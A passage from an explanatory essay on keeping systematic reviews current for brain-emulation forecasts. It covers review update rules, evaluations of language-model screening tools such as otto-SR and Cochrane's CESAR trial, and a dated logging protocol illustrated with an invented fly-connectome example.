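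A team can use Garner and colleagues' third step to decide whether to revise a review. If a search finds nothing that would affect the findings or the review's credibility, the team only has to record the new search date. Otherwise, it revises the text and describes how both the methods and the findings differ from the previous edition. Garner and colleagues want publishers to keep every old edition available. Forecasters need these editions because a forecast made in 2026 can be judged fairly only against what its author could have known in 2026.

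A team also needs a rule for when to stop updating a review. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality chooses between updating a review, archiving it and continuing to watch for new studies. An emulation review could move from regular searches to occasional checks once a question, such as whether anyone can map a whole fly brain, has a clear answer. The steroid example is a reason to keep the occasional checks.

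How often to search depends on how quickly the field moves and how much a delay matters. With a median lifetime of three years, the formula above gives a 2% chance that something important appears within a month, 6% within three months, 11% within six months and 21% within a year. Doctors may need to know about a new finding within weeks, but for forecasts that reach decades ahead, a search every six months plus automatic alerts for papers that cite the main datasets is probably enough.

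### Language models as reviewers

Software can reduce the workload. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Many later abandoned the tools, and the main obstacle was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

Older tools rank records and leave the decisions to people, while newer ones use language models to make them. One of the most ambitious is otto-SR, described in a June 2025 preprint by a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. The preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on two tasks.

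| Measure | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers accepted (sensitivity) | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant papers rejected (specificity) | Same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The system missed about one relevant paper in 30, while the human researchers missed almost one in five. It also made about a third as many errors as they did in copying out data. Their 20% error rate in copying data is somewhat higher than usual. Tahmasebi and colleagues put the rate in published reviews at around 15% of extracted items, with most of the errors minor. For screening, Cao and colleagues counted the original reviewers' final decisions as correct, so the system would be marked wrong for accepting a paper that those reviewers had wrongly rejected.

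They then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and in the median review it wrongly excluded none. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches. The new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. Significance therefore changed in a quarter of the reviews, far more than the 3% to 9% of updates that usually change a review's conclusions, but a result can gain or lose significance without changing the advice a doctor would take from it.

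Cao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the 12 reviews took two days instead of about 12 years of work. In their revised abstract, they omit both figures and explain that two people reviewed every discrepancy. Human checking matters because even a small error rate produces many errors across so many records. If the system wrongly accepted 2.1% of the irrelevant records, as in the first test, people would have to reject about 3,000 papers to keep 114.

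Outsiders have had little opportunity to confirm these results. *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page by a health librarian, notes that the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026. The librarian had spoken to them and offered suggestions, but could not assess the tool without access to it. According to the trade news service Knowledgespeak, Cochrane believes that many evaluations of such tools have methodological flaws and come from the tools' own developers.

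The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* collects further objections from librarians and review specialists. A language model can select different studies when someone repeats or slightly rephrases a question, which makes the review hard to reproduce. Many tools also search only freely available papers. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a medical library in Texas, warned that these tools give users a false sense of having searched everything.

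In November 2025 Cochrane and three other review organisations said in a joint statement that reviewers must test an AI tool thoroughly before using it and remain responsible for whatever it produces. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who co-wrote the statement, told The New Republic that there was not enough evidence for "a blanket roll-out" of any of these tools.

### An independent test

Cochrane is running its own comparison, called CESAR, which tests tools during real updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes the design. For screening abstracts, screening full papers and extracting data, the researchers compare people working alone, people working with a tool and the tool working alone. They also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results stay the same, which addresses the complaint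 about reproducibility.

Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane shortlisted nine, including otto-SR, and selected Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The researchers can drop a tool during the study and add another without starting again, a design borrowed from drug trials. They drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. They drop a data extraction tool if more than 3% of its results contain major errors, meaning ones that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

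The second screening rule is more lenient when a review has few relevant papers. A tool that finds 45 of 50 relevant papers has a sensitivity of 90%, but the confidence interval reaches almost 96%, so it stays in the study. A tool that finds 180 of 200 has the same sensitivity, but its interval reaches only about 93%, so the researchers drop it. With 10 to 15 reviews in CESAR, the researchers will identify poor tools more easily than they can distinguish good ones from excellent ones.

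CESAR is more independent than a developer's own test, but not completely independent. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He has no personal financial interest in either selected tool.

*Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* reports that combining models improved sensitivity but produced more false positives. For example, if two models each find 90% of relevant papers and their mistakes are independent, keeping every paper that either model accepts raises sensitivity to 99%. If each model also accepts 2% of irrelevant papers, the combination accepts almost 4% of them. In practice the gain would be smaller, since models tend to make mistakes on the same papers.

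A language model could let a very small team search for new emulation research every six months. But developers have tested these systems mainly on medical reviews, where studies follow standard designs. A reviewer should first try the model on papers already known to be relevant, including some on microscopy and some on worm behaviour. A person should also check every result that would change a forecast, because these results will be few and important.

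### An update protocol for emulation forecasts

A forecaster can apply these methods routinely by keeping a dated table of prerequisites. The public data behind the 2025 report provide many of the starting values. The example table below gives the year of the evidence in brackets. Each threshold is a result that should lead the forecaster to recalculate the forecast.

| Prerequisite | Latest position | Threshold | Forecasts affected |
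|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | Complete maps of both sexes (2025) | Maps accurate enough to tell individual flies apart | Fly |
| Mammal wiring | One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, mostly not proofread (2025) | A fully proofread cubic millimetre with a published cost | Mouse and human |
| Recording | No species with over 90% of neurons at single-spike resolution (2025) | First recording that achieves this | Mainly the species recorded |
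| Responses to stimulation | About two thirds of neuron pairs in the worm's head (2023) | A model that predicts held-out responses with R² above zero | Worm, and to a lesser extent fly |
| Inferring activity from structure | No reliable method (2025) | Real wiring predicts held-out activity better than scrambled wiring in a vertebrate | All, especially human |
| Hardware for a human brain | 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (2026) | A tenfold fall in the cost of the required memory | Human |

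The hardware threshold concerns memory because Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware limits for mammalian brains are memory and the connections between processors, rather than processing power. A forecaster who thinks neuromodulation and plasticity matter would have to add rows for them and get the figures from somewhere other than the 2025 report.

The forecaster should choose the thresholds before the results arrive. Otherwise it is easy to decide that an exciting paper was important and a disappointing one was not. The routine then runs as follows:

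1. Every six months, repeat the searches and check the public data for corrections.
2. Compare each new result with its threshold, and check that the log does not already contain the same result from another source.
3. If it crosses the threshold, change the probability of that prerequisite and recalculate the forecast.
4. Record the date, the evidence, the old and new probabilities and the reason, even if nothing changed.
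5. Replace any threshold that has been crossed with a harder one.

Small changes belong in the log too, since several can add up to a large one. A forecaster might publish a revised forecast only when the logged changes total at least two percentage points.

### The male fly connectome as a test

The map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain presented in September 2026, makes a good trial. In this invented example, an accurate but generic fly emulation by the end of 2034 depends on three things, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones succeed. The forecaster gives 80% to good enough wiring, 50% to good enough data on activity, and 50% to a model that works with both:

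0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%

The threshold for wiring was a complete map of a second fly, because modellers can compare two maps to find connections that are common to both. The male map crosses it. The forecaster raises the first probability to 90%, and not to 100%, because comparing a male with a female mixes differences between the sexes with individual differences and mapping errors. The forecast rises by 2.5 percentage points:

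0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%

The same forecaster follows Schons in assuming that someone must emulate a small brain before a human one. To keep the example simple, only a fly's brain counts. The forecaster gives a human emulation by 2050 a 10% chance if a fly emulation succeeds by 2034, and no chance otherwise. The human forecast therefore rises from 2% to 2.25%. Even this rise is probably too large, since success with a fish or a worm could also satisfy Schons's condition.

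The new map doesn't change the 10% forecast for humans. A human brain has at least 25 million times the volume of a fly's, and microscopes can't record from most of it. The female fly map had already shown that researchers could trace a brain of this size, so a second one is little evidence that they could trace a much larger one. If the team had needed far fewer hours of proofreading per neuron than the female map took, that would have been a reason to raise the human forecast too, because faster proofreading would also help with mammals.

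In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed what appears to be the same map. A forecaster who read their report should have made the change then, and the log would keep them from making it again.

| Date | Evidence | Change | Fly by end of 2034 | Human by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None (starting forecast) | – | 20% | 2% |
| October 2025 | Male fly map in the 2025 report | Wiring from 80% to 90% | 22.5% | 2.25% |
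| September 2026 | Google article on apparently the same map | None | 22.5% | 2.25% |

The last row should also account for the year that has passed without a fly emulation. If the chance of success were the same every year, this would lower the forecast from 22.5% to about 20% and cancel the gain from the map. But Schons's earliest date for a fly is 2029, so a forecaster who agrees with him did not expect success in the first year and should keep the fly forecast close to 22.5%.
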